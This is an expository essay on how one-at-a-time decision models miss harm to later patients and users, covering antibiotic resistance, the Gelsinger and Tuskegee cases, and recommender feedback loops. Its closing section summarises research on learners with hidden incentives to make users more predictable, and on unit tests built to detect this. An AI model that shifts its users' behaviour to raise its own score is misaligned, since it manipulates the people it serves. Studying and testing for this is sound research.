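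### Ten thousand prescriptions

Suppose a clinic treats 10,000 patients in turn, each with one prescription. A broad drug, which works against many kinds of bacteria, cures 95% of patients, and a narrow drug cures 90%. Each use of the broad drug also encourages resistance, which lowers every later patient's chance of a cure, on either drug, by 0.002 percentage points. The effect on the next patient is far too small for any doctor to notice.

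If the clinic always uses the broad drug, it gains 0.05 cures per patient, or 500 in all. But the second patient's chance of a cure is 0.00002 lower because of the first, the third patient's is 0.00004 lower, and the last patient's is about 0.2 lower. These reductions add up to 0.00002 × (0 + 1 + … + 9,999), or about 1,000 lost cures. The clinic ends with about 500 fewer cures than if it had always used the narrow drug.

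Its episodic regret is nevertheless zero, because regret compares each patient's treatment with the best one available when she arrived, and the broad drug was always 5 percentage points better. A clinic that always chose the narrow drug would have a regret of 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, despite curing 500 more people.

| Plan | Expected cures | Episodic regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always broad | 8,500 | 0 |
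| Always narrow | 9,000 | 500 |
| Narrow for 7,500 patients, then broad for 2,500 | 9,063 | 375 |

The last plan is the best possible one. A broad prescription gains 0.05 for the patient who takes it and loses 0.00002 for each later patient, so it is worth using only when fewer than 2,500 patients remain.

The harm is also hard to see from inside the clinic. A trial that randomly assigned the two drugs to alternate patients would show a 5-point advantage for the broad drug throughout, because resistance lowers both groups' results equally. Even compared with a second clinic that used only the narrow drug, the clinic using the broad drug would be ahead on total cures for the first 5,000 patients, with a lead of about 62 after 2,500.

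This is carry-over, and it breaks either stable response or independent start, depending on whether the patient's recorded state includes resistance.

### Evidence from beds, neighbourhoods and villages

Hospital beds allow an unusually direct test of whether one patient affects the next. Daniel Freedberg and colleagues studied more than 100,000 pairs of patients who occupied the same bed in turn at four New York hospitals, as CIDRAP News reported in *Prior bed occupants may raise risk for hospital C diff*. They looked for infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have cleared other bacteria from the gut. Infection developed in 0.72% of patients when the bed's previous occupant had received antibiotics and in 0.43% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, the risk was 22% higher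 in the first group, or roughly one extra infection per 1,000 patients.

The infection probably spreads through spores, which can survive on surfaces for months. *The role of the hospital bed in hospital-onset Clostridioides difficile*, an analysis of more than 25,000 hospital stays, also found a higher risk in beds that an infected patient had previously used. Neither study was randomised, and adjustment removed much of the gap in the New York figures, so other differences between the patients may explain some of the remaining gap.

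The evidence on resistance itself covers larger areas. In *Association between urinary community-acquired fluoroquinolone-resistant Escherichia coli and neighbourhood antibiotic consumption*, Low, Neuberger and colleagues studied about 300,000 urine samples containing *E. coli* from adults in 1,733 Israeli neighbourhoods. Among women, the odds that the bacteria were resistant to fluoroquinolones, a class of broad-spectrum antibiotics, were 1.51 times as high in the fifth of neighbourhoods that used the most of these drugs as in the fifth that used the least. The ratio for men was 1.50. At these ratios, if 14% of samples were resistant in a low-use neighbourhood, about 20% would be resistant in a high-use one.

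*Neighborhood antibiotic use tied to risk of resistant bacteria* (CIDRAP News, 2019) reports that the association between neighbourhood antibiotic use and resistant bacteria held among people who had not taken the drugs in the previous year. The researchers attributed 46% of resistant cases in women to their own antibiotic use and 25% to use in their neighbourhood. But patients with resistant bacteria tended to live in more crowded areas, and crowding could increase both infections and prescriptions.

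*Global Fluoroquinolone Resistance Epidemiology and Implictions for Clinical Use* describes a similar pattern among 72 general practices in the west of Ireland. Resistance to ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, was 3% in practices that prescribed it once a month and 5.5% in those that prescribed it ten times a month. If the whole difference built up over the four and a half years of the study, each extra prescription added about 0.00005 to the resistance rate. This conversion is rough and covers only one drug in small practices, but it suggests that the 0.00002 in the worked example isn't unreasonably high.

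Randomised trials have so far failed to detect resistance spreading from treated to untreated communities. In a large trial in Niger, researchers assigned whole villages to either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo, given twice a year to children under five. In trials in sub-Saharan Africa, this treatment has reduced child deaths by 14% to 18%, but in the Niger trial resistance rose sharply among the treated children. If resistance also spread into placebo villages, that would make the two groups look alike and hide the harm. *Geographic spillover of antimicrobial resistance from mass distribution of azithromycin* (Srivathsan, Arzika and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 placebo villages and did not find higher resistance where more of the surrounding villages had received the drug (correlation −0.05, P = 0.83).

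The treatment also had no clear effect on untreated people in the treated villages. Peterson, Arzika and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Spillover of Antimicrobial Resistance to Untreated Children 7–12 Years Old*, estimated that resistance was 3.4 points higher among untreated older children in treated villages than in placebo villages, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.1 to 10.8. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of 16 points, but not one of 3 or 4. A separate household trial, reported in *Indirect effect of oral azithromycin on the gut resistome of untreated children*, found a small increase in resistance among untreated children living with a treated child, but chance could explain it.

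These trials are evidence against a large spillover between villages when small children take a single dose every six months. They are weaker evidence against a large spillover within a hospital or a town where doctors prescribe every day. The evidence for spillover in those places is observational, but it comes from several settings, and the mechanism is well understood.

### Programs that learn to prescribe

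Many prescribing programs aim only to cure the current patient. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* uses reinforcement learning to choose a first treatment that is more likely to clear a stomach infection. *Learning to search efficiently for causally near-optimal treatments* (2020) tries to find an effective antibiotic quickly in intensive care, using data from 1,362 patients. It treats the resistance of each patient's bacteria as fixed because bacteria seldom become resistant during a single stay. That assumption is reasonable within one stay but doesn't cover the next patient, and the paper notes that resistance patterns change over time.

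Other researchers put a penalty in the reward. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, used records of urinary infections in which laboratories had tested each sample against several drugs. For a given drug, their reward is

r = ω × Y + (1 − ω) × (1 − C),

where Y is 1 if the drug works and C is 1 if it is a broad one. With ω = 1, resistance in the community has no weight, and the policy chooses whichever drug is most likely to work, which tends to be a broad one. As ω falls, the policy moves towards narrow drugs. Boominathan and colleagues learned a set of policies for different weights, and report that their methods could beat doctors on both counts, curing more patients with fewer broad drugs. In related work from 2020, Sanjat Kanjilal and colleagues reported 67% less use of second-line drugs than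 doctors' actual choices, and 18% fewer prescriptions that the bacteria resisted. Some broad prescribing evidently wasn't helping the patients who received it, so part of the conflict between present and future patients disappears with better predictions.

In the 10,000-patient example, this reward favours the broad drug when ω is above 0.952 and the narrow drug when it is below. Raising ω from 0.95 to 0.96 would switch every prescription to the broad drug and result in 500 fewer cures. Real patients differ, so prescriptions would shift more gradually. The penalty stays the same whether resistance in the town is rare or common, because the policy has no information about it.

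Lee and Blumberg (2026), in *abx_amr_simulator*, include that information. In their simulator, prescribing a drug builds up pressure towards resistance, which slowly leaks away when use falls. An S-shaped curve converts the pressure into the chance that a new infection is resistant. The learner observes the resistance level, possibly late or with errors, and receives the reward

R = (1 − λ) × (average benefit to patients) + λ × (score for low resistance).

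The user chooses λ. In Lee and Blumberg's simulator, an episode is a whole run with new patients at every step, not a single patient. The paper introduces the software and gives no results for trained policies, so it doesn't show how a learner would behave at different values of λ.

Even with λ = 0, a learner has a reason to preserve a drug, because the cures it would otherwise lose later belong to the same episode. But this reason weakens towards the end of the run. In the worked example, a perfect learner rewarded only for cures would adopt the last plan in the table and switch to the broad drug for the final 2,500 patients, which makes sense only if nobody needs antibiotics afterwards.

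### Putting a price on resistance

Those who defend treating each patient as an episode can reply that the reward should include a penalty for resistance each time the program prescribes the broad drug. In the worked example, the right penalty is 0.00002 × n, where n is the number of patients still to come. For the first patient it is about 0.2, four times what she gains from the broad drug. A program that maximises the reward with this penalty, one patient at a time, follows the best plan in the table. Under the same reward, always choosing the broad drug has a regret of about 560, which equals the number of cures it loses compared with that plan.

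The example favors this solution because resistance harms later patients equally, whichever drug they receive. If resistance harmed only patients who received the broad drug, the correct penalty for today's prescription would depend on how many later patients would receive that drug. That number depends on the program's future policy, which itself depends on the penalty. The penalty and the policy would therefore have to be worked out together, which means planning for the whole sequence of patients.

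It is also unclear who should decide how much weight to give the social harm of an antibiotic prescription. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models doctors who each have their own weight. If a doctor rates the harm of leaving a bacterial infection untreated at α and the social harm of a prescription at β, she prescribes when the chance of a bacterial infection exceeds β/α. A doctor for whom β is a tenth of α prescribes when that chance is above 10%, while a colleague for whom it is half prescribes only above 50%. Patients have reason to prefer the first doctor, and *Social learning of prescribing behavior can promote population optimum of antibiotic use* (2018) names demand driven by individual self-interest as a cause of overprescribing. A hospital also has an incentive to set the weight too low, since many of the people harmed will be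 treated elsewhere or not at all. A regional health authority would be better placed to choose the weight, if it could measure the harm.

The harm each prescription does by adding to resistance is difficult to measure. *Uses of mathematical modeling to estimate the impact of mass drug administration* cites a meta-analysis in which 67% of 243 studies found a positive association between antibiotic use and resistance, yet concludes that the relationship still isn't well understood. Errors in the estimate matter. If the true harm in the example were 0.000004 per prescription, a fifth of the assumed figure, always using the broad drug would produce 9,300 cures, 300 more than the narrow drug.

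The clinic could learn from its own results how much using the broad drug harms later patients, but only slowly. If it used only the broad drug, its average cure rate would be 94% for the first thousand patients and 92% for the second. A drop of that size could easily be due to chance or a bad winter. By then, every later patient's chance of being cured would be 4 percentage points lower. If resistance never receded and the clinic used only the narrow drug from then on, it would still finish with about 260 fewer cures than if it had used only the narrow drug from the beginning.

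Some resistance fades over time. *Effect of Fluoroquinolone Use in Primary Care on the Development*, a study of hospital patients in northern Italy, found that people who had taken fluoroquinolones had 2.67 times the odds of carrying resistant *E. coli* in the first year and 1.54 times in the second, with no detectable increase after that. These figures describe a patient's own risk, and resistance across a town might fade more slowly because resistant strains can keep passing between people. Lee and Blumberg list irreversible resistance as something to add to their simulator.

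When the loss may be permanent, there is a case for starting with the narrow drug. If the broad drug is harmless, giving the first 2,000 patients the narrow one means 100 fewer cures, and the clinic can switch at any time. But narrow prescriptions provide no evidence about the harm from broad ones, so that evidence must come from elsewhere.

A very large loss is also hard to include in the calculation. Suppose each broad prescription had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a strain that would prevent a million cures. The fair penalty for each prescription would be 10, while the most a patient can gain is 1. The regret bound assumes rewards within a fixed range, so it would have to grow about elevenfold to allow for this penalty, and the whole calculation would depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

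### Patients who share only a hospital

Patients at the same hospital can have similar results without affecting one another. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Generalized Fitted Q-Iteration With Clustered Data*, with first-year doctors who received health messages on their phones. The doctors worked at institutions across the United States, and step counts were correlated among doctors at the same institution, even after the researchers adjusted for what they had recorded about each person.

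In Hu and colleagues' model, a common shock, such as a week of night shifts, can raise or lower several people's results at once. But each person's next state still depends only on her own present state and treatment, apart from chance. The best policy is therefore the same as it would be for independent people, and ordinary learning methods still find it with enough data. They need more data because two people with the same shock provide less information than two unconnected people. Hu and colleagues' method takes the correlation into account, which reduced regret by about 10% when the correlation was weak and 80% when it was strong. Because nobody's treatment harms anyone else in this model, the correlation only makes learning less efficient.

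Records alone often can't show whether patients had similar outcomes because of a shared cause or because one patient affected another. Suppose a hospital's records show that two patients on the same ward recovered slowly. If the cause was a shortage of nurses, giving the first patient a different drug would have made no difference to the second. But if the first patient passed on a resistant strain, a different drug might have prevented the second patient's infection. Distinguishing these causes usually requires varying how many people nearby receive a treatment, which can mean randomising whole hospitals or towns.

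The same doubt applies to the young doctors. Hu and colleagues list social and peer interactions among the possible reasons for the correlation. If a message prompts one doctor to take a colleague out for a walk, it also changes the colleague's step count, and the paper's model no longer fits.

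## Trial deaths and abuses that affected later patients

A patient's treatment can also affect people who never come near her. If she dies in a trial, regulators may stop other trials that people were waiting to join, or a sponsor may withdraw. If it emerges that doctors deceived her, people who read about it may stop seeing doctors.

### Jesse Gelsinger's death

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. OTC deficiency is an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. His case was mild, and diet and drugs controlled it well, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. The trial was designed to find a safe dose, so he had little to gain from it. He volunteered because the results might help others.

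The researchers gave him a working copy of the gene, carried by a modified adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds. Over the next four days several of his organs failed and his brain stopped functioning. His family withdrew life support, and he died on 17 September.

Unlike the six men at Northwick Park, Gelsinger was treated after 17 other participants, whose results could have served as a warning. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Researchers Seek Answers After Gene-Therapy Patient Dies* reports that none of them had serious side effects. But the lead researchers later admitted that they should have told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sooner about earlier patients' reactions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn's gene therapy program suspended* (2000). They insisted that the delay had not led to Gelsinger's death.

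The university stopped the trial at once. In October the FDA suspended two cancer trials by the drug company Schering-Plough that used a similar virus, and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation paused two studies it sponsored. Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* that the FDA suspended all eight trials at the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy on 21 January 2000.

The FDA's letter listed 18 "serious deficiencies" in the institute's oversight of the OTC trial. The institute had not properly documented informed consent for some patients. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, two monkeys had died in a similar study, and the institute did not report this until late October 1999. That was nearly a year after the study ended and more than a month after Gelsinger's death. The FDA said that trials could resume once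 the institute proved it could oversee them properly. In May 2000, the university instead decided that the institute would no longer run human trials.

The death therefore closed trials to people who had no connection with Gelsinger. The researchers also lost the trust of his father, Paul, who had at first defended them and blamed the FDA for lax oversight. His support began to waver after the January suspension. In 2001 he wrote that research volunteers most want a system they can trust. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust* opens with this remark.

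### Whether the death set gene therapy back

Many accounts go further and blame the death for a long delay to the whole field. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* makes the claim in its title. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* attributes a near halt in development to the 1999 death and later cases of leukaemia in children given gene therapy for an immune disorder.

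The evidence for such a delay is much weaker than the evidence for the closures. A worldwide register kept by the *Journal of Gene Medicine* lists a handful of new trials for 1990 and a little over a hundred for 1999. The yearly number then stopped growing, but it still averaged about a hundred over the next decade.

Several other things could explain why. Biotechnology shares fell with the rest of the technology market in 2000, so money would have been harder to raise anyway. The leukaemia cases led to a separate halt. According to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, in January 2003 the FDA stopped all trials that used retroviruses to alter blood stem cells, after a second child in a French trial developed a leukaemia-like illness, and it eased the ban in April. Gene therapy had also made little progress since its first clinical trial in 1990, according to the same review, so it would have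 struggled to attract money even without a death.

Gelsinger's death may have helped some later patients. *Small populations, big impact* (2026) credits it with stricter oversight and more attention to immune reactions, but warns that disproportionate responses to such events can delay treatment for people with rare diseases. James Wilson, who ran the institute and owned stock in the company developing the therapy, stayed in the field and has since worked on treatments for spinal muscular atrophy and an inherited form of blindness. These treatments use a different virus, which generally provokes weaker immune reactions. The death ended human trials at Wilson's institute and probably slowed work with adenoviruses, but nobody has shown that it delayed gene therapy by a decade.

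### The disclosure of the Tuskegee study

Lost trust can keep people away from care even when no regulator has stopped it. The best-known attempt to measure this concerns the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed black men with untreated syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. The 399 men believed they were receiving free care, and doctors withheld penicillin even after it became available. By the end, 28 of the men had died directly of syphilis, 40 of their wives had caught it and 19 of their children had been born with it, according to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005). A record of only the men's health would have left out their families and anyone who lost trust in doctors when newspapers exposed the study in 1972.

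In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2016; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), Alsan and Wanamaker estimated how the news affected older black men across the country. They expected the effect to be largest among men who resembled the victims and lived near them. They therefore examined doctor's visits, hospital stays and deaths among black men aged 45 to 74, comparing the years before and after 1972, black men with either white men or black women, and places near Tuskegee with places farther away.

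Suppose that after 1972 the gap in death rates between black and white men widened by 5 per 1,000 near Tuskegee and by 2 per 1,000 far from it. The estimated effect would be the difference, 3 per 1,000. Anything that harmed black men equally across the country cancels out, as does anything that harmed all men near Tuskegee. The actual model treats distance as continuous instead of dividing places into near and far. The table gives the estimated change for each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, which is about 680 km for the use of care and 810 km for deaths.

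| Outcome for older black men | Compared with white men | Compared with black women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's visits per year | −1.29 | −0.97 |
| Chance of a hospital admission in a year | −1.7 points | −1.2 points |
| Death rate from chronic disease | about +5% | about +9% |

Black men's visits to doctors fell 20% to 30% from their earlier average. Men who did go into hospital stayed longer, which Alsan and Wanamaker interpret as a sign that they arrived with more advanced illness. If so, independent start fails in two ways, because fewer men came and those who came were sicker. The estimates imply that the disclosure cut black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, or about 35% of the 1980 gap between black and white men.

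Some checks support this interpretation. Near Tuskegee, visits to the doctor didn't fall in the same way among black women, white men or black boys. Black men there did not become less likely to see a dentist, which one would expect if they were avoiding doctors in particular.

Another check is less convincing. Alsan and Wanamaker measured distance from each of the other states instead of from Tuskegee, and the effect on doctor's visits was weaker in 92% of cases. About four of the 49 states thus gave a result at least as strong, though some of these may be Alabama's neighbours. The main analysis also leaves out Los Angeles and San Francisco, because distance did not seem to work as a measure there. A second analysis, based on migration from Alabama, includes both cities and finds a smaller but still statistically clear effect on deaths.

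In The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*, Bill Gardner pointed out that something else might have happened in the American South-East around 1972. He also found it hard to believe that black women, who knew about Tuskegee too, would show no effect. Alsan and Wanamaker argue that women had already had more contact with doctors through childbirth, so one piece of bad news changed their opinion less. There is little direct evidence on mistrust. Black men nearer Tuskegee were more likely to distrust doctors in 1998, but there are no earlier survey answers for comparison.

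Robert Kaestner's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024) is a harsher critique. Kaestner accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have created mistrust, but after re-examining the data he concludes that Alsan and Wanamaker used faulty methods and provided no credible evidence of a rise in deaths. Alsan and Wanamaker do not appear to have published a reply. The 1.5-year estimate is therefore best treated as disputed.

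Mistrust also doesn't always lead people to refuse. The Tuskegee Legacy Project surveyed people about how likely they were to take part in health research (Claudio 2007, *Environmental Justice*). Black respondents were about as willing as white ones, although they were more afraid that researchers would treat them as guinea pigs. This counts against the common belief that Tuskegee explains low black participation in trials. It doesn't refute Alsan and Wanamaker, because willingness to join a study is different from going for a routine check-up.

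Even a far smaller effect would be large compared with the harm to the men in the study. More than two million black men aged 45 or over lived in the United States in 1972. If the news shortened their lives by only three days on average, they would have lost over 16,000 years of life in total, more than if all 399 men had each lost 40 years.

### One death among ten thousand patients

The harm from closing a treatment programme is easier to calculate than the harm from lost trust. Suppose a programme would treat 10,000 patients, at 1,000 a year, with an average benefit of 0.2 units each. Patient 100 dies. Her death is recorded as a loss of 1, the most that one patient can lose on this scale. If the programme closes because of her death, the remaining 9,900 patients lose an average of 0.2 units each, or 1,980 in total.

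Complete loss fails because patient 100's reward includes her death but not the 1,980, and continuation fails because no episode follows hers. Regret also leaves out the 1,980 because it covers only the patients the programme treats.

Suppose instead that the programme stayed open, but its learning algorithm responded to the death by withholding treatment from every later patient. Those patients would still arrive and the best policy would still have treated them, so the regret would rise by 1,980. The same people would miss the same treatment in both cases, but the loss would count as regret only when the algorithm withheld the treatment.

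Leaving out this loss also distorts decisions made before anyone dies. Suppose a higher dose would add 0.02 to the first patient's benefit and one in 1,000 to her risk of death. If only her own reward counts, the higher dose is worth taking, because the added risk lowers that reward by only 0.001 on average. But if her death would also close the programme and deprive later patients of about 2,000 units of benefit, the same risk adds an expected loss of about 2, a hundred times the 0.02 she gains.

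The algorithm could assign the whole loss to the patient whose death caused the closure, as with the penalty for antibiotic resistance. At patient 100 the assigned loss would be 1,981, and the regret bound would have to grow in proportion. The algorithm would also need information beforehand about how a regulator will react to a death. It cannot learn this by trial and error, because the first closure ends the programme.

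### When a halt is a loss and when it is a correction

So far the example assumes that the treatment works. If it harms patients by 0.2 each on average, closing the programme after patient 100 spares the remaining patients a total loss of 1,980. On the day of the death, regulators may not know whether the treatment helps or harms.

Suppose regulators think there is a 90% chance that the treatment helps and a 10% chance that it harms. Continuing the programme has an expected benefit of 0.9 × 1,980 − 0.1 × 1,980 = 1,584. If they pause it for six months and the investigation settles the question, 500 patients miss treatment. The other 9,400 receive it only if it helps, so the expected benefit is 0.9 × 1,880 = 1,692. The pause is better unless regulators are more than about 95% sure that the treatment works. A two-year pause would be worse than continuing, with an expected benefit of 1,422, and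 permanent closure would bring no benefit.

A halt is therefore a correction if later patients face the same danger and the time is used to investigate it. Stopping treatment that the danger doesn't affect, or continuing the halt after the question is settled, is a loss.

Stopping the OTC trial was a correction by this standard, because one of the 18 people treated had died, later participants would have received the same virus, and the trial offered them little personal benefit. The 2003 halt was also a correction, since the retrovirus could switch on a cancer-causing gene in other patients. The halt was short, and the FDA's advisers discussed how trials for life-threatening diseases could go ahead with safeguards. A long ban could have been deadly for a child with a fatal immune disorder and no suitable bone marrow donor.

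The suspension of the institute's other seven trials is harder to judge, because the FDA's findings concerned the oversight of the OTC trial. Stopping the other trials protected their patients if those trials had the same failings, but patients in any well-run trial would have lost their places for no medical reason.

Investigations after a death can also uncover information that should already have reached later patients. After Gelsinger died, the National Institutes of Health asked researchers for past results and learned of 691 serious adverse events in adenovirus trials. Researchers had reported only 39 of them promptly. The episodic model assumes that each patient benefits from what happened to earlier ones, but much of the information needed for that had been missing.

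The exposure of the Tuskegee study had a similar benefit. It ended the study and led to hearings that prepared the way for the National Research Act of 1974, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. The law better protected people in later research, although it could not help a man who had stopped having his blood pressure checked. Secrecy might have preserved his trust, but it would also have let the study continue, so the abuse is to blame for any harm the disclosure caused.

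Halting a programme breaks continuation even when the halt is justified, and a regret bound is of little use if the programme closes early. The chest clinic's bound is uninformative below about 8,000 patients, and this programme would have closed after 100.

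## Recommender users whose numbers and tastes depend on past recommendations

A recommender system chooses which video, article or product a person sees next and learns from what she clicks on or watches. A simple way to apply the episodic model is to treat each visit as an episode with one decision. But a visitor who sees a dull clip may not return, and if she does, she may like different things because of what she saw last time. One dull clip won't close the whole site, though, as Jesse Gelsinger's death closed trials.

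Independent start fails when recommendations change who visits, and stable response fails when they change what a given visitor likes. The two failures can look alike in a site's records. If clicks on political articles rise from 10% of visits to 20%, more people who like politics may be visiting, or the same people may have become more interested in it.

### Successes that attract similar users

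Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, study changes in who arrives. Their platform shows each new user one of several items, and each user visits only once. If she likes item a, she responds well to it with a fixed probability μₐ, and if she doesn't like it, she never does. The chance that the next user likes item a is

λₐ = (Sₐ + θₐ)^α ÷ Σ (S_b + θ_b)^α, summed over all items b.

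Sₐ is the number of past successes with item a, and θₐ is a positive constant representing the item's initial popularity. The exponent α sets how strongly past successes attract similar users, and when α = 0, past successes have no effect.

Suppose there are two items, α is 1 and both constants are 1. The better item succeeds with 50% of the users who like it, and the worse item with 30%. If the worse item has had ten successes and the better one none, the chance that the next user likes the better item is 1/(1 + 11), or 1 in 12. The chance would be 1 in 122 with α = 2, and about 1 in 4 with α = ½.

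The worse item is the right choice for that next user, because it succeeds with probability 11/12 × 0.3 = 0.275, against 1/12 × 0.5 = 0.042 for the better item. A site that counts regret one user at a time records no loss for showing her the worse item. The site then attracts more people who like that item, although an audience that liked the better one would eventually average 0.5 successes per visit instead of 0.3. The clinic that always prescribed the broad antibiotic had the same problem.

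If the site now corrects the mistake by showing only the better item, it needs 24 users on average for the first success and about 84 for ten, at which point the two tastes are equally common again. Without the worse item's ten early successes, ten successes for the better item would have taken about 26 users.

### How the standard algorithm gets stuck

A standard method for such problems is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. Like the algorithm of Dann and colleagues, it chooses the option with the highest optimistic estimate. Each item's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(γ ln t ÷ n), where t is the number of users so far, n is the number who have seen the item, and γ is a constant. The bonus grows while the site does not show an item, so an item whose early rewards were low by chance is normally shown again.

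In Shah and colleagues' model, that chance may come too late. A rough calculation (not the paper's proof) uses the success rates above and γ = 3, the value in their simulations. If the better item never succeeds, UCB shows it to only about 77 more users each time the total number of users grows tenfold. Meanwhile the worse item keeps succeeding, and after 1,000 users only about 1 new user in 300 likes the better item. If the better item has had no success by then, its expected number of successes among all future users is about 0.06, however many arrive.

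Shah and colleagues prove that UCB has a positive probability of never earning a reward on the best item. Their theorem doesn't give the size of this probability, which may be small. But any fixed positive probability makes the expected regret grow linearly with the number of users. A 1% chance of getting stuck would add about 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 per user to the expected regret indefinitely, or 2,000 over a million users. The average gap per user therefore stays above zero here, whereas it fell towards zero in the chest clinic's bound.

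Past successes on the wrong item increase regret even for the best possible algorithm. The table gives the lowest order of regret that any algorithm can guarantee over T users, with an example that sets the omitted constants to one.

| Strength of the effect | Lowest possible order of regret | With a million users |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | ln T | 14 |
| 0 < α < 1 | T^(1−α) × (ln T)^α | about 3,700 (α = ½) |
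| α = 1 | (ln T)² | about 190 |
| α > 1 | (ln T)^α | about 190 (α = 2) |

The third row is the easiest to explain. To find the better item reliably, an algorithm must try every item often enough to collect about ln T successes on the worse one. Each of those successes keeps attracting people who like the worse item. Their share of the audience falls roughly as 1/k after k successes on the better item. Adding these shares, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … up to 1/T, gives about ln T for each success on the worse item, so the total loss is around ln T × ln T.

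A weak effect can be worse than a strong one. With α = ½, the audience eventually moves towards the better item, but so slowly that early mistakes matter for a very long time. Mistakes don't affect the audience when α = 0, because it never changes.

Shah and colleagues' solution, Balanced Exploration, shows each new user the item with the fewest successes so far. Once every item has reached a set number of successes, it permanently adopts the item that needed the fewest showings. This is almost the reverse of UCB, because an item that does badly gets more showings. Since the items have nearly equal numbers of successes throughout, each taste stays about equally common and every item gets a fair test.

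In their simulations with 30,000 users, the set number is about 48 successes. The better item should need about 190 showings to reach it and the worse one about 320, so the test uses less than 2% of the users. Choosing items at random for a while and then committing to the apparent winner doesn't work as well, because a lucky early success attracts more users with the same taste. In the simulations it did about as badly as UCB. A refined version of Balanced Exploration drops poor items early and achieves exactly the order in the table, but it requires the value of α and was sensitive to its settings. The basic version comes very close to the same order and requires only the number of users who will come.

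### An audience with a single taste

These results measure the platform's regret against a benchmark that shows everyone the best item from the start. This benchmark shifts the audience until almost everyone who comes likes that item, and an algorithm with low regret must shift its audience in the same way. Shah and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a platform can deliberately move its audience towards the most profitable group.

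This may be sensible for a shop that sells climbing gear. It is much less attractive for a news site, one of the paper's examples, where liberal articles draw liberal readers and conservative articles draw conservative ones. In the two-item example, a site that could recognise two equally large groups of readers and give each what it liked would earn an average of 0.4 per visit. The benchmark earns 0.5 but loses half the readership. People who stop coming have no reward in the model, so it doesn't count their loss, and complete loss fails. If the site is the only local newspaper, that loss could easily matter more than the extra 0.1 per visit.

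The model also supplies exactly one user at every step, so a new user always replaces anyone who leaves. It therefore understates the harm that departures do to a real site, whose user base can shrink.

### Losing users altogether

*Batched Bandits with Crowd Externalities* (Laroche, Safsafi and colleagues, 2021) lets the number of users vary. Its example is a service that updates its policy once a day and can run with or without advertisements. Advertisements earn money but annoy people, so fewer come the next day. Without advertisements, the service loses money but attracts more users, up to a fixed capacity.

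Suppose each user who sees advertisements earns the service 1 unit and leads to 0.9 users the next day, while each user who doesn't see them costs it 0.2 and leads to 1.2. A service that starts with 1,000 users and always advertises earns 10,000 in total before its audience disappears. If it shows advertisements to two-thirds of its users, the audience stays at 1,000 and the service earns 600 a day. It earns less at first, but its total is ahead by the twelfth day and keeps growing. Laroche and colleagues show that when a service can be both profitable and stable, the best plan is roughly to invest until the audience reaches capacity, then earn as much as possible while keeping it there.

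An ordinary bandit algorithm treats each user as a separate decision, so it would settle on the option with the highest immediate reward. In this example, it would advertise to everyone until no users were left, and by the usual measure it would have no regret. Laroche and colleagues also rule out standard reinforcement learning by trial and error. The service has only one history, and an experiment that drives every user away ends it, so learning could not continue.

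Their own algorithm is optimistic, like UCB, but here optimism helps because it makes the algorithm try options that might bring in more users, which protects the audience while it learns. Thompson sampling did so badly that they left out its results. Its random draws are sometimes pessimistic, which can make it act too early as if the service were doomed and use up the audience. Optimism failed in the other model because the algorithm was optimistic about rewards and ignored which users would come next.

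The model requires the service to observe how many future users each interaction brings. A real company would struggle to do that because users who leave rarely say which advertisement made them go. All the experiments were simulations, and neither team used data from a real platform to estimate how strongly past recommendations affect arrivals.

### Learners that change their own users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers changes in users' tastes as well as changes in who the users are. It defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news site causes such a shift when its inflammatory articles drive away moderate readers. The outage at the call centre doesn't count, because the learning system didn't cause it. Such shifts can be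 good, as when a collision warning changes the accident data by preventing accidents.

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning to predict its users better or by making them easier to predict. Designers usually want only the first. A natural precaution is to score each prediction separately, so that the recommender gets no credit for its effect on later ones. Krueger and colleagues built two small tasks, which they call unit tests, to check whether this precaution works.

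In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting zero for both is best for the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. If both have a variance of 1, this raises the current round's squared error by about 0.25 and lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that treats each round separately should still predict zero.

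The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays against its own previous choice, with these rewards:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and subtracts a full point in the next round. The learner's score covers only the current round, so it should always defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because cooperating gives up reward now and improves its position later.

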